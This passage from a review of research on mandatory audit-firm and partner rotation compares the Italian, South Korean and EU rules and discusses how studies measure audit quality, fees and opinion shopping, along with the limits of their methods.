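All four measures moved in the expected direction in the third term, and the difference between the first and third terms was statistically significant in the regression and the two share-price tests. For the median company, with sales of €172 million, 1.2% of sales is about €2 million. That is noticeable for one company but small compared with the measure's ordinary variation, which had a standard deviation of 10.9% of sales.

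How good this news is depends on whether more cautious accounts are better accounts. Cameran and colleagues also ran the regression separately for companies with positive and negative abnormal accruals. In the third term, the positive figures fell by 0.9% of sales, moving closer to zero, while the negative figures fell by 1.7% of sales, moving further from it. Under the absolute measure that Horton and colleagues use, the second group's accounts would have become worse. An auditor that makes a company set aside too much for bad debts may be protecting itself against blame, but readers of the accounts still get the wrong profit figure.

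The sample also leaves out some of the companies that matter most to the argument. Cameran and colleagues excluded companies that changed auditors voluntarily, including any that dropped an auditor after three or six years for being too strict. The remaining companies all kept their auditor until the law forced a change. Their auditors may have given way to keep the client, as the theory implies, or may have had little to dispute, and the high rate of renewal is consistent with both explanations.

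The legal setting could also matter. Italy scores 6.22 on an index of auditors' litigation risk, the same as France and Germany, while the United States scores 15. Where shareholders sue more readily, auditors have more reason to be strict in every term, and Cameran and colleagues accept that the third term might then differ less from the earlier ones.

### Voluntary changes and smaller audit firms

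Before they studied the three terms, Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta measured audit quality by how much Italian companies appeared to manage their earnings. In *Auditor tenure and auditor change* (2009), they found that quality tended to improve when a company changed its auditor voluntarily and to suffer when the law forced the change. Quality also tended to improve as the auditor's tenure lengthened.

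An incoming auditor lacks client-specific knowledge whether the change is voluntary or forced, so the loss of knowledge alone cannot explain why the results are opposite. But the two groups of companies also differed in other ways. A company that changes voluntarily may be unhappy with a weak auditor or have new managers who want cleaner accounts, and it can choose a convenient moment. A company at the nine-year limit may have to part with an auditor that was doing well. Voluntary changes also ended engagements of three or six years, while forced changes ended engagements of nine. The 2009 comparison therefore suggests that a company's reasons for changing auditor matter, but it does not show that the same company would have done better by choosing for itself.

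The size of the audit firm may matter too. DeAngelo expected small audit firms to be less independent, which would leave more for rotation to correct. Corbella, Florio and colleagues (2015), in *Audit firm rotation, audit fees and audit quality*, found that accounts improved after rotation among clients of smaller audit firms but did not change significantly among clients of the Big 4. An earlier version, *Mandatory Auditor Rotation, Audit Fees and Audit Quality* (2012), had not separated the two groups and reported an improvement after mandatory rotation in general.

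Smaller audit firms serve only a small part of the Italian market. When Cameran and colleagues removed them from the 2016 study, they lost 82 of 1,266 observations, about 6%. A few unusual companies can easily distort an estimate for such a small group. Some companies in the group may also have moved to a larger audit firm when they rotated, and their accounts could have improved because of the new firm's resources rather than because it was new.

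Corbella and colleagues' result for the Big 4 is consistent with the 2015 fee study, which also found no significant effect in the year of rotation. Horton and colleagues, who mainly studied partner changes, likewise found that firm rotation before 2006 was largely unrelated to their measures of earnings quality. However, Italian studies have repeatedly found that accounts look better in the later years of an auditor's tenure than in the early ones.

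### Why tenure cannot separate learning from the coming handover

The Italian studies agree on that pattern more than their conclusions suggest. In the 2015 study, Cameran and colleagues treated the weak early years as evidence against rotation, because a new auditor has to learn about the client. In the 2016 study, the strong later years are evidence for rotation, because an auditor whose contract cannot be renewed has less reason to give way to the client. Horton and colleagues note that these explanations cannot be distinguished using the data.

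The difficulty comes from the fixed nine-year maximum, because each additional year with the client also brings the handover one year closer. The table shows this for one auditor, using invented quality scores under two opposite assumptions. In the fifth column, only learning matters, and each past year with the client adds two points. In the last column, the auditor learns nothing useful, but quality rises by two points for each year closer to the handover.

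| Year of tenure | Years already spent with the client | Years left after this one | Renewals still to win (before 2006) | Quality if only learning matters | Quality if only the handover matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 62 | 62 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 64 | 64 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 66 | 66 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 68 | 68 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 70 | 70 |
| 7 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 72 | 72 |
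| 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 74 | 74 |
| 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 76 | 76 |

The last two columns are identical. A researcher who knew every score exactly still could not say which assumption was true, so a larger sample of companies under the same rule would not help. The algebra is short. Suppose that

quality = a + b × (years spent) + c × (years left)

Years left always equal 8 minus years spent, so this becomes

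quality = (a + 8c) + (b − c) × (years spent)

Only the difference b − c can be estimated from the data, and in the table it is 2. This fits learning alone (b = 2, c = 0) or the handover alone (b = 0, c = −2), but it fits b = −1 and c = −3 just as well. In that case each year of familiarity makes the audit worse, as supporters of rotation fear, and the approaching handover more than offsets the harm. So the improvement over an auditor's tenure does not prove that familiarity is harmless.

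Whether mandatory rotation raises or lowers audit quality depends on which explanation is right. Average quality over the nine years is 68 under either one. If only learning matters, and it stops after the ninth year, an auditor who stayed on would remain at 76, so forced rotation lowers quality by about eight points in the long run. If only the handover matters, an auditor who never had to leave would stay at 60, so rotation raises quality by eight points.

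If auditors are lenient because they want to win renewals, audit quality should jump between years six and seven, once the last renewal is behind them. If quality rises because auditors learn about the client, the improvement should be more gradual. The results of the 2016 study are mixed. Average abnormal accruals fell by 0.8 points from the first term to the second and by another 0.8 from the second to the third, which suggests steady improvement, but in the regression the second drop was twice the first. The earnings response coefficient hardly moved in the second term and more than doubled in the third. That looks like a jump, but it could also reflect investors knowing when the auditor has to leave. The estimates are too imprecise to show whether the improvement was gradual or sudden, and it isn't known whether learning about a client proceeds at an even pace.

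Since 2006 Italian auditors have had no renewal to win, even in their first year, which is why Cameran and colleagues thought the new rule a step in the right direction. The change can also help explain the earlier leniency better than more data from the old rule could. If renewals alone caused the leniency, audits since 2006 should have been about equally strict in all nine years. If strictness still rose over the nine years, that would suggest learning or the approaching handover, but it would not show which. However, the new rule came soon after partner rotation and international accounting standards, either of which could also have changed the accounts.

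An unexpected change in the departure date would be more useful, because it changes how many years the auditor has left but not what the auditor has already learned. The short-lived law of 2005 might have provided such a change by raising the limit from nine years to twelve, but it introduced partner rotation at the same time. The collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 unexpectedly forced its American clients to find new auditors. Cameran and colleagues report that studies of those clients conflict. The new auditors also had reason to examine the clients with unusual suspicion.

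The cleanest evidence would come from randomly assigning similar companies different limits, such as five and nine years. In year five, auditors in both groups would have four years of experience with their client, but only those with the five-year limit would be about to leave, so a difference in quality would suggest an effect of the approaching handover. Comparing each group's final year would instead show the value of four more years with the client. Researchers would also need to record working hours, because the shorter limit could discourage auditors from learning about the client.

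## South Korea: audit-firm rotation from 2006 to 2010 and what followed

South Korea also required listed companies to change audit firms at fixed intervals, but only from 2006 to 2010. Researchers can therefore compare Korean audits with and without the rule, which they cannot do in Italy because its rule is much older.

### Firm rotation on top of partner rotation

Until 1982 Korean regulators assigned an auditor to every listed company. After that, companies chose their own, and by the late 1980s auditors competing for work had begun to accept aggressive accounting, according to *The Effects of Regulated Auditor Tenure on Opinion Shopping* (2024). Lawmakers responded in 1997 by requiring companies on KOSPI, the main stock market, to keep an auditor for at least three years, so they could not quickly dismiss a strict one. The rule began to apply to KOSDAQ, the second market, in 2002. Partner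 rotation also became mandatory in 1997, at first after five years and, from the early 2000s, after three.

*Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Big4 Effect on Audit Quality* (Choi, Lim and Mali, 2017) describes how investigators traced the 1999 collapse of the conglomerate Daewoo to falsified accounts, and how another large company, SK Global, overstated its earnings by 1.5 trillion won in 2003, when partner rotation was already in force. The government decided that changing the partner was not enough, and in December 2003 it published a rule limiting companies to six years with the same audit firm.

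The limit took effect in 2006 for all listed companies, and years already served counted towards it. A company that had used the same audit firm for six years by the end of 2005 had to hire a different firm for 2006. Partner rotation continued alongside the new rule.

In July 2008 the market regulator proposed dropping the limit because audit costs had risen and the benefits did not justify them. Choi and colleagues also cite Korea's move to international accounting standards and businesses' objections to paying for two kinds of rotation at once. Parliament passed the repeal in 2009, and it took effect in 2011.

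| Period | Who chose the auditor | Limits on the audit firm's tenure |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1982 | Regulator | Set by the regulator |
| 1982–1996 | Company | None |
| 1997–2005 | Company | At least three years (KOSDAQ from 2002) |
| 2006–2010 | Company | At least three years, at most six |
| From 2019 | Company for six years, then regulator for three | The regulator's choice takes over after six years |

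### What a temporary rule can show

In Italy, every extra year with a client also brought the handover a year closer, so researchers could not separate the effect of tenure from that of the approaching handover. In Korea, they could compare auditors with the same tenure before and after the rotation rule took effect. An auditor in its sixth year with a client in 2002 had no legal departure date, while one in its sixth year in 2008 was about to leave. If nothing else had changed between 2002 and 2008, a difference in the quality of their audits would come from the approaching departure.

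Korean companies had also kept their auditors for very different lengths of time when they came under the rule. Among 334 companies that had to change auditor between 2006 and 2009, Choi and colleagues found that 26% had kept the old firm for exactly six years and 22% for more than ten, including one company that had kept it for 25. Researchers can therefore check whether a company loses more when a longer relationship ends.

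The rule lasted five years, one year less than the maximum term it allowed. An auditor hired in 2006 would not have reached the limit until the end of 2011, after the rule had ended. The auditors who had to leave between 2006 and 2009 had all started by 2003, before the government published the rule. Researchers can therefore use the Korean data to study how auditors behave when they learn partway through that they must leave, and how their successors begin. One of the main objections to rotation was that an auditor who knows its departure date from the start may be discouraged from learning about its client, and the data cannot be used to test this.

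The repeal could have provided a second test, since any effect of the rule should fade once it ended. But the new accounting standards arrived at almost the same time and changed the accounts that researchers would have to compare.

### No significant change in accruals, but higher fees

The best-known study of the rule is *The Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation on Audit Quality* (Kwon, Lim and Simnett, 2014). It compared companies that had to change auditor with companies that had kept the same auditor for a long time before 2006, when rotation wasn't required, and with companies that changed auditor voluntarily after a short tenure while the rule was in force. The abnormal accruals of companies that had to rotate did not differ significantly from those of either group. The study therefore found no evidence that rotation improved or worsened audit quality by this measure, though it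 could not rule out a small effect in either direction.

Korean companies disclose both audit fees and audit hours, so Kwon and colleagues could also study costs. Companies that had to rotate paid significantly more than companies had paid before 2006, but less than companies that were keeping their auditors at the same time, because fees had risen generally. For example, if an audit cost 100 million won before the rule, and continuing clients later paid 130 million while newly rotated ones paid 115 million, the rotated companies paid 15% more than before but about 12% less than continuing clients. The Korean discount resembles the one that incoming auditors gave in Italy.

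Fees and hours also rose at companies that did not have to change auditor, which Kwon and colleagues suggest is because the rule affected the whole market. Two possible theoretical reasons are the embarrassment effect and auditors charging more in later years to recover their start-up costs over a shorter engagement. But any other change that made Korean audits more expensive after 2006 would produce the same pattern, and the rule covered all listed companies, so none could serve as a control group.

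### Less favourable results from following each company

Choi and colleagues argued that splitting the data at 2006 mixes companies at different stages, because they reached the six-year limit in different years. They instead aligned the 334 companies by the year each had to change auditor. They compared the companies' accounts under the new auditor with their accounts from the six years before the change, and with the accounts of 144 companies that had changed auditor voluntarily.

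The absolute size of the companies' abnormal accruals rose by roughly a third from their own earlier years, from an average of about 8.5% of total assets to about 11.5%. Their abnormal accruals were also two to three percentage points larger than those of companies that changed auditors voluntarily. Choi and colleagues concluded that the rule had reduced audit quality because new auditors knew too little about their clients.

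Their results are more mixed than that conclusion suggests. When they kept the plus or minus sign of the accruals, they found no significant change from the companies' earlier years, which agrees with Kwon and colleagues. When they tested profit-raising and profit-lowering accruals separately, the profit-raising ones had grown, by 0.6% of assets on one measure, and the profit-lowering ones had not changed significantly. Regulators worry about profit-raising accruals, but this increase is much smaller than three points.

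The result also depends on which earlier years are used for comparison. Choi and colleagues divided the six years before the change into two three-year terms. Absolute accruals under the new auditor were significantly larger than in the second term, when the old auditor was about to leave, but mostly not significantly different from those in the first. Their figures for the raw increase are also inconsistent, since their averages imply about two percentage points of assets, while their direct tests of the same difference give 1.1 and 1.4.

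Companies that had kept their old auditor longer saw a larger rise in absolute accruals after the change, as one would expect if the departing firm took more knowledge with it. The rise was smaller among the 85 companies that moved from a smaller audit firm to one of the Big 4, although the difference was only marginally significant. Choi and colleagues attribute it to the large firms' expertise, so part of the benefit to these companies may have come from the kind of auditor they hired rather than from the change itself.

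*Conservative Reporting and Incremental Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation Policy* reports on samples of the same size, 334 and 144 companies, but measures how quickly earnings reflect bad news. In Basu's test, which uses share prices, the drop in earnings associated with a 10% fall in share price was smaller after the forced change than before, by 0.75% of assets. A second test, which uses negative operating cash flow, also showed that accounts became less cautious. Both tests also found less cautious accounts at these companies than at companies that had changed auditors voluntarily.

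The financial crisis complicates the first comparison. Of the 334 companies, 205 changed auditor in 2008 or 2009, so all their accounts under the new auditor date from the crisis years. Share prices fell at many companies in those years for reasons unrelated to their own business. That weakened the link between prices and earnings, which would appear as less caution in Basu's test. The equations do not control for the year. This is less of a problem for the comparison with voluntary changers, because both groups come from 2006 to 2009. *Conservative Reporting* also wrongly cites Kwon and colleagues as finding that rotation reduced audit quality.

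### Forced changes against voluntary ones

*Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, a Korean study with the same title as Cameran and colleagues' Italian one, compares the first audit after a forced change of auditor with the first audit after a voluntary change. Its results favour mandatory rotation. Abnormal accruals were smaller after forced changes, and the new auditors were more likely to give financially distressed companies a first going-concern opinion, which warns that a company may not survive. Clients don't welcome this warning, so auditors' greater willingness to give it is some evidence of independence.

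Studies that compare forced with voluntary changes therefore disagree on whether forced changes give better results, worse results or no significant difference. One reason is that the studies cover different periods after the change. The study that found better results looks only at first-year audits, so both groups have an auditor who is new to the client. Choi and colleagues followed companies for up to four years after a forced change and did not limit the comparison group to first-year audits either. A new auditor may be unusually strict, and some of that strictness could have disappeared by the second or third year.

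The motives of voluntary changers matter more, as they did in Italy. A company that rotates by law will look good next to companies that dropped a strict auditor and bad next to those that dropped a poor one. Neither comparison shows what would have happened if the company had kept its auditor. A company's own earlier years are a more relevant benchmark for judging the rule, as long as the researcher can account for what else changed over time. Measured that way, the results of the Korean studies range from no significant change to a decline.

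### Departing auditors and lenient successors

*Departing and Incoming Auditor Incentives, and Auditor-Client Misalignment under Mandatory Auditor Rotation* (Bae, Kallapur and Rho, 2013) tested the arguments about incentives more directly. It found no evidence that departing auditors cleaned up the accounts or that their successors caught problems they had overlooked. Departing auditors worked fewer hours just before they left, whereas Cameran and colleagues found no drop in effort in Italy.

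They also found that, among companies forced to rotate, those that gave up an auditor specialising in their industry had more audit hours and larger absolute abnormal accruals than the rest. A company can lose an auditor well suited to it as well as that auditor's accumulated knowledge, and the successor's additional hours did not make up for the loss.

Investors tend to be suspicious when a company changes auditor by choice, so a legally required change may also give a company cover for hiring a more lenient auditor. *The Effects of Regulated Auditor Tenure on Opinion Shopping* tests this idea on 12,867 yearly observations of 1,877 companies from 2000 to 2009. It uses a statistical model to estimate how likely each company was to receive an unfavourable audit report from its existing auditor and from a new one. It counts a company as an opinion shopper if the company kept or switched to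 the auditor with the lower estimated risk.

The three-year minimum on auditor tenure lowered the probability of opinion shopping by about 14 percentage points. The six-year maximum then raised it by about the same amount, returning it to roughly its level without either rule.

The method classifies 47% of the observations as opinion shopping, but a company that decided by tossing a coin would land in that category half the time, so only changes in the share are informative. The maximum tenure also applied to every company from 2006, which makes its effect hard to separate from other events. When the 2024 study's model allowed for differences between years, the estimated increase was about as large as before but only marginally significant. The increase remained among companies that were still free to keep their auditor, so the forced changes themselves did not create it.

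Investors may nevertheless have approved of the rule. The same study cites 2019 work by Kim and colleagues, who found that companies had a lower cost of equity under mandatory rotation, meaning shareholders accepted a lower expected return. Shareholders may have been responding only to the appearance of auditor independence.

### When the regulator chooses the auditor

Kim and Yi (2009), in *Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?*, found better accounts after compulsory changes of auditor in Korea, but they studied auditor designation rather than the 2006 rule. Under designation, regulators can make companies that seem likely to manipulate their earnings replace their auditor with one the regulators assign, typically for one to three years. Kim and Yi found significantly lower abnormal accruals at companies with designated auditors than at companies that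 chose their own, and lower ones than at companies that had changed auditor voluntarily.

Bae, Choi and Kallapur (2021), in *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*, studied the same practice and found no evidence of better audits in the absolute size of abnormal accruals, audit hours, the auditors' opinions or how often companies met or just beat profit targets.

Differences in the measures used may explain much of this disagreement. Kim and Yi were interested in accruals that raise profit. Suppose one company's abnormal accruals are +6% of assets and another's are −2%, and a strict auditor lowers both by four points, to +2% and −6%. The signed average falls from 2% to −2%, which looks like a large improvement, but the absolute average stays at 4%. Whether the audits got better depends on whether the second company's accounts had been too optimistic.

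Regulators also select these companies because they expect problems. Their accounts might have been worse than average under any auditor, which would hide a benefit of designation. But managers who know that the regulator is watching may behave better whoever audits them, and researchers could mistakenly attribute that improvement to the auditor.

In 2019 Korea introduced periodic auditor designation, which applies whether or not a company is under suspicion. As Kim and Kim describe it in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, a company chooses its own auditors for six consecutive years, and then the regulator appoints one for the next three. They measured earnings smoothing, in which managers shift profit between years to make results look steadier, and found that periodic designation was associated with better financial reporting.

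Designation differs from ordinary rotation in who controls the next appointment. Under the 2006 rule, a company had to change auditors but could look for a lenient replacement, and firms competing for the contract had a reason to seem accommodating. A designated auditor does not need the client's approval to get the job or to keep it for the three years. The auditor leaving after the free years also has more reason to be careful, because the client has not chosen the successor who will review its work.

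The company still loses its old auditor's knowledge, and it can no longer choose a replacement that knows its industry. Bae, Kallapur and Rho's results on specialists suggest that this could be harmful if regulators match companies with auditors badly.

Kim and Kim's result combines the effect of having a new auditor with the effect of having one the company did not choose. To separate the two effects, researchers would need companies that had to change auditor in the same year, with some choosing the successor and others having one assigned by the regulator. Korea has tried both arrangements on a large scale, but almost a decade apart and under different accounting standards.

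## The 2014 European Union reform and the evidence across countries

Italy and South Korea adopted audit-firm rotation individually, while the European Union introduced it for all its member states at once through *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014). The regulation has applied since 17 June 2016 and covers "public-interest entities", which are mainly listed companies, banks and insurers.

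The financial crisis prompted the reform because auditors had not warned about troubled banks. European law already required partner rotation after seven years, but in a 2010 discussion paper the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, doubted that this was enough. Florio reports that the Commission thought the familiarity threat persisted and that departing partners might take clients with them. It also hoped firm rotation would help smaller audit firms win work from the Big 4.

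### A ten-year limit with two extensions

Under the regulation, a company may keep the same audit firm for at most ten years, up from the six the Commission first proposed. Member states may set a shorter limit, or allow a longer one in two cases. If the company holds a public tender when the basic period ends and the same firm wins, the total can reach 20 years. If the company appoints a second firm to share the work (a joint audit), the total can reach 24. Shareholders must approve the extension on the audit committee's recommendation. Once the maximum period ends, the national regulator can grant two more years in exceptional cases.

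After a firm reaches the limit, neither it nor any other member of its network within the Union may audit the client for four years. The partners in charge of an audit must leave after seven years and wait three before returning. The firm must also rotate its other senior staff one at a time. To limit the loss of client-specific knowledge, the departing firm must give its successor relevant information and access to the reports it made to the audit committee. Joe and Vandervelde's experiment suggests that the successor will not learn everything from these documents.

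The tender extension gives auditors a reason to be lenient that a fixed departure date does not, because a firm competing for ten more years can lose the client by being strict. In the experiment by Hatfield, Agoglia and Sanchez, auditors raised fewer discrepancies when the client was inviting bids. The regulation is meant to reduce this risk by putting the audit committee in charge of the tender and requiring it to propose at least two candidates and justify its preference. How well this works depends on how much influence managers have over the committee.

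The regulation staggered the first forced changes so that companies would not all need new auditors at once. A company that had used the same firm for 20 years or more in June 2014 could not renew the engagement after 17 June 2020. For relationships of 11 to 20 years, the date was 17 June 2023. Newer relationships came under the ordinary ten-year limit. A company that hired its auditor in 1990 could keep it for about 30 years, while one that hired its auditor for the 2008 accounts reached the limit with the 2017 accounts, unless its country allowed an extension.

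### Seventeen national versions

The options produced very different rules. Willekens, Dekeyser and Simac (2019), in *EU Statutory Audit Reform*, a study for the European Parliament, counted 17 combinations among the then 28 member states. Eighteen countries allowed an extension for tendering and nine allowed one for joint audits. The table shows the maximum number of years in some member states when the study appeared. Several countries had stricter rules for banks.

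| Country | Basic limit | With a tender | With a joint audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 5 | No extension | No extension |
| Bulgaria | 7 | No extension | No extension |
| Italy | 9 | No extension | No extension |
| Netherlands | 10 | No extension | No extension |
| Spain | 10 | No extension | 14 |
| France | 10 | 16 | 24 |
| Belgium | 9 | 18 | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 20 | No extension |
| Germany | 10 | 20 | 24 |

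A Polish company had to change its audit firm at least every five years, while a German one could keep the same firm for up to 24 years. In countries with the full tender extension, a company that reaches the ten-year limit must invite bids but need not change its auditor. Any study that treats the reform as a single rule therefore averages the effects of compulsory rotation and compulsory tendering.

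### More changes of auditor, mostly within the Big 4

Willekens and colleagues used this variety to compare countries. They classed 11 countries as strict, because no extension there could take an audit firm's tenure to 20 years, and the other 17 as flexible. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares. Four equal firms would give 4 × 0.25², or 0.25, and a single firm would give 1.

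| | Strict, start | Strict, 2017 | Flexible, start | Flexible, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined market share of the Big 4 | 95% | 87% | 90% | 91% |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Companies that changed auditor during the year | 10% | 17% | 5% | 10% |

The first two rows start in 2013 and the third starts in 2014. Auditor changes became more common in both groups, but concentration fell only in the strict countries, where it had been higher to begin with.

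Several details make it doubtful that rotation caused the fall. The index in the strict countries had already dropped to 0.28 by 2015, before the regulation applied. Most of the decline in the Big 4's share came in 2016, yet about 7% of that year's auditor changes in these countries were from a smaller firm to the Big 4 and only 3% were in the other direction. The mismatch was larger among banks and other financial companies, where the Big 4's share fell from 95% to 75% in 2016 although only 2% of the changes took a client from the Big 4 to a smaller firm. A few very large clients may have driven these figures. Willekens and colleagues do not claim that the strict rules caused the difference.

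Most companies that changed auditor chose the same kind of firm. In the strict countries in 2017, about 62% of changes were from one Big 4 firm to another and 25% were between smaller firms. Roughly 167 of every 1,000 companies changed auditor, including about 14 that left the Big 4 for a smaller firm and nine that did the opposite.

The European Commission's *Study on the Audit Directive* (2022), which outside contractors prepared, covers a longer period and reaches a similar conclusion. More than half the companies it examined changed auditor between 2016 and 2020, but the Big 4 kept a high share of the market. Companies often invited smaller firms to bid, but these firms were less likely to take part when the company was large, had a complicated structure or operated in many countries. According to *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment*, rotation gives smaller firms more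 chances to compete, but frequent competition may favour firms with more money to spend on whatever attracts clients.

### Small changes in fees

Willekens and colleagues studied costs using 18,442 yearly observations of non-financial listed companies from 2013 to 2017. They allowed for differences in size, profitability, industry, country and type of auditor. After the reform, audit fees were about 3% higher, while fees for other services from the same auditor were about 28% lower. Total fees did not change significantly.

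The higher audit fees may have little to do with rotation. The reform also capped what an auditor could earn from a client for other services at 70% of the client's average audit fee over three years. Audit fees rose by 14% among companies whose payments for other services were above the 70% level in 2015, and did not rise significantly among the rest. Auditors may have charged more for audits to recover the income they were losing from other services, and some companies may have reclassified other services as audit work.

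The type of rotation rule made little difference to audit fees for non-financial companies. Their fees rose by 4.0% in strict countries, which was only marginally significant, and by 2.5% in flexible ones. Financial companies' fees rose by 17% in strict countries and did not change significantly in flexible ones, but this sample was smaller, with 1,113 observations. Both analyses compare fees before and after the reform without a control group of companies outside it, so the results could reflect other changes around 2016.

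The data also stop in 2017, three years before the first deadline for the oldest relationships, so many of the auditor changes in the sample were voluntary or early. The 2022 study for the European Commission found that costs fell at most companies that had not held regular tenders before. Incoming auditors in Italy and South Korea also charged less at first, but in Italy later fee increases more than offset the discount.

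### Audit quality after 2016

Neither official study established whether audits improved. Willekens and colleagues did not settle whether the changes in competition and cost would affect audit quality, and the Commission's study relied on the opinions of people involved. Florio searched for research published up to November 2022 and found no study of audit quality across several EU countries after the reform.

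Federsel (2024), in *Fresh‐look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, suggests a more direct way to look for the benefit. European auditors describe "key audit matters" in their public reports, the issues that mattered most in that year's audit. If a new auditor takes a fresh look at a company, the list should change. The list is closer to the auditor's own work than abnormal accruals are, but a new firm might also describe the same issues differently out of habit, or list new ones that turn out to be harmless.

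The staggered deadlines could provide a good comparison. Suppose two companies in the same country had used their auditors for 19 and 21 years in June 2014. The second company would normally have had a new auditor by 2021, but the first could wait until 2023. Since such companies are under the same national law and had kept their auditors for almost equally long, the new auditors would be a likely reason if companies just above the 20-year line had better accounts in 2021 and 2022 than companies just below it.

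Some companies below the line would have changed auditors early, perhaps because they were unhappy with the one they had. Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing all companies above the line with all companies below it, whether or not they changed auditors. The estimated difference would be smaller than the effect of changing auditors, but the companies' motives would not distort it. The result would apply to relationships of about 20 years, and replacing an auditor after ten might have a different effect.

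### Who says that rotation works

Surveys fill part of this gap, but respondents have something to gain or lose. In the 2022 study, audit committee representatives said that rotation had improved quality, independence and competition, and auditors agreed to a lesser extent. A Big 4 firm loses established clients under the rule and must bid for new ones, so its staff have reason to dislike it. A smaller firm may hope to win some of those clients. Audit committee members recommended the new auditor and may not want to say that they chose badly.

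Audit firms also told Willekens and colleagues that they were working more hours and that multinational groups had become more complicated to audit. This may explain some of the rise in fees, but the explanation comes from the firms that charge them. Willekens and colleagues also surveyed companies, but they received only 30 replies from non-financial companies and warned against drawing conclusions from those replies.

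Of the 18 questionnaire studies in Florio's review, 16 concerned firm rotation, and most of these asked for opinions before the rule came into force, when respondents had not yet experienced it. In South Africa, auditors, finance directors, audit committee chairs and fund managers expected unintended consequences, including higher costs for both auditors and clients. Harber and colleagues later interviewed South African audit committee chairs whose companies had changed firms before the rule required it. The chairs reported that the fresh perspective was more useful than they had expected and that losing the old auditor's knowledge did less harm. Because these companies chose to change early, they may have been the ones best placed to benefit.

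### Why 43 to 41 is not a draw

Florio's review covers 128 studies of firm and partner rotation published between 2000 and 2022. Florio classifies 43 as favourable to rotation, 41 as unfavourable, 33 as neutral and 11 as mixed. The 92 studies that dealt mainly with audit quality divide similarly, with 32 favourable, 29 unfavourable, 22 neutral and nine mixed.

These totals do not show that rotation has no effect. They count every study equally, although the smallest survey had 21 participants and the largest archival study had about 87,000 observations. They also ignore the size of the effects. If ten studies found a tiny benefit and ten found serious harm, the totals would be equal even though the average effect was harmful.

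Neutral results are especially easy to misread. Suppose that rotation really improves some quality score by 1 point, and that ten equally large studies each measure this with a standard error of 0.7. A study's estimate must reach about 1.4 points to be statistically significant, and on average only about three of the ten will reach it. A reader who counted three favourable and seven neutral results might conclude that rotation probably had no benefit. But pooling the ten studies would shrink the standard error to 0.7/√10, or 0.22, and an average improvement of 1 point would then be more than four standard errors from zero, which is clear evidence of a benefit.

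Pooling the real studies would be much harder, because many of them did not observe firm rotation. Of the 80 studies that dealt only with firm rotation, 52 came from countries that had never required it, including 26 from the United States. Most of the American studies looked at tenure instead. They found better accounts and fewer audit failures among companies that had kept their auditors longer, and treated this as evidence against rotation. But companies that keep their auditors also differ from the rest in other ways. Florio notes that the few experiments that rotated auditors did not find the harm these studies implied.

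Results tend to be more favourable in countries that have used the rule. Archival studies in Brazil, Italy, Nigeria and Turkey found positive or neutral effects on quality, according to Florio, while those in Indonesia and South Korea found declines. This comparison is biased because a country where rotation goes badly may repeal it, as Indonesia and South Korea did, so the countries that still have the rule will tend to be those where it caused fewer problems.

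Florio says the 2015 Italian fee study by Cameran and colleagues found better audits among clients of smaller audit firms. That study covered only Big 4 clients, so Florio seems to have confused it with the work of Corbella and colleagues. The mistake barely affects the review's total of 128, but it matters more for a claim about Italy, because the review includes only four Italian studies.

### Countries that refused or withdrew the rule

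The United States has required partner rotation since 1978, first after seven years and, since the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, after five. In 2003 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal policy for Congress, advised against moving straight to firm rotation because of its cost and the loss of knowledge. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American audit regulator, asked for comments on firm rotation in 2011. Most of the 684 letters it received were against the idea, and it never made a formal proposal. In 2013 the House of Representatives passed a bill to prohibit the board from requiring firm rotation, but the bill did not become law.

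*Audit regulation and auditors' behaviour* explains that American regulators instead require auditors of public companies to disclose the year they began serving the client, starting with financial years ending on or after 15 December 2017. This lets investors decide whether the relationship has lasted too long. In Australia, a parliamentary committee recommended in 2020 that companies hold a public tender every ten years or explain why they have not.

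Spain adopted firm rotation and withdrew it in the 1990s, soon after it began. Archival studies later found that rotation had benefited auditor independence in Spain, so the repeal was not a response to evidence of harm. The 2014 regulation brought the rule back, and Spanish companies must now change audit firms after ten years, or 14 with a joint audit, unless the regulator grants an exception. The Czech Republic and Greece had also dropped earlier versions of the rule before the European Union required them to adopt it again.

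South Africa introduced partner rotation in 2009 and announced in 2017 that firm rotation would follow in 2023. Some companies changed their auditors years before the deadline. In May 2023, shortly after the rule took effect, the Supreme Court of Appeal set it aside because the audit regulator had no legal power to impose it. The court did not decide whether rotation improves audits.

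## Changing the audit partner while keeping the firm

A company that changes its audit firm gains a fresh examiner and loses the old firm's knowledge of the company at once, so studies of firm rotation can measure only the combined effect. Partner rotation comes closer to separating the two effects, because a new person makes the final judgements while the firm keeps much of what it knows about the client.

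### What a new partner inherits

Horton and colleagues point out that a partner change carries only a moderate risk of errors, because the firm's methods, working papers and most of the team stay in place. Joe and Vandervelde's experiment suggested that working papers don't pass on everything, but a new partner can ask the staff who worked on last year's audit why they accepted a figure. The firm also doesn't have to win the client again, so it has less reason to cut its first-year fee below cost.

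The departing partner takes away knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as how the finance director behaves under pressure or which explanations later turned out to be wrong. The change also ends the close relationship with managers that worries supporters of rotation. But the successor often comes from the same team, and so brings a less fresh view than a rival firm would.

Changing only the partner should do less harm than changing the firm if the main drawback of rotation is lost knowledge. But a new partner may change little if the main problem is the firm's desire to keep the client, which would remain.

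### Italian partner changes from 2006 to 2012

From 2006, Italian listed companies had to change their audit partner after six years and their audit firm after nine. The partner limit rose to seven years in 2013. In the simplest sequence under the six-year limit, one partner served for six years, a colleague from the same firm served for three, and then a new firm took over with its own partner. The same companies therefore went through both kinds of change.

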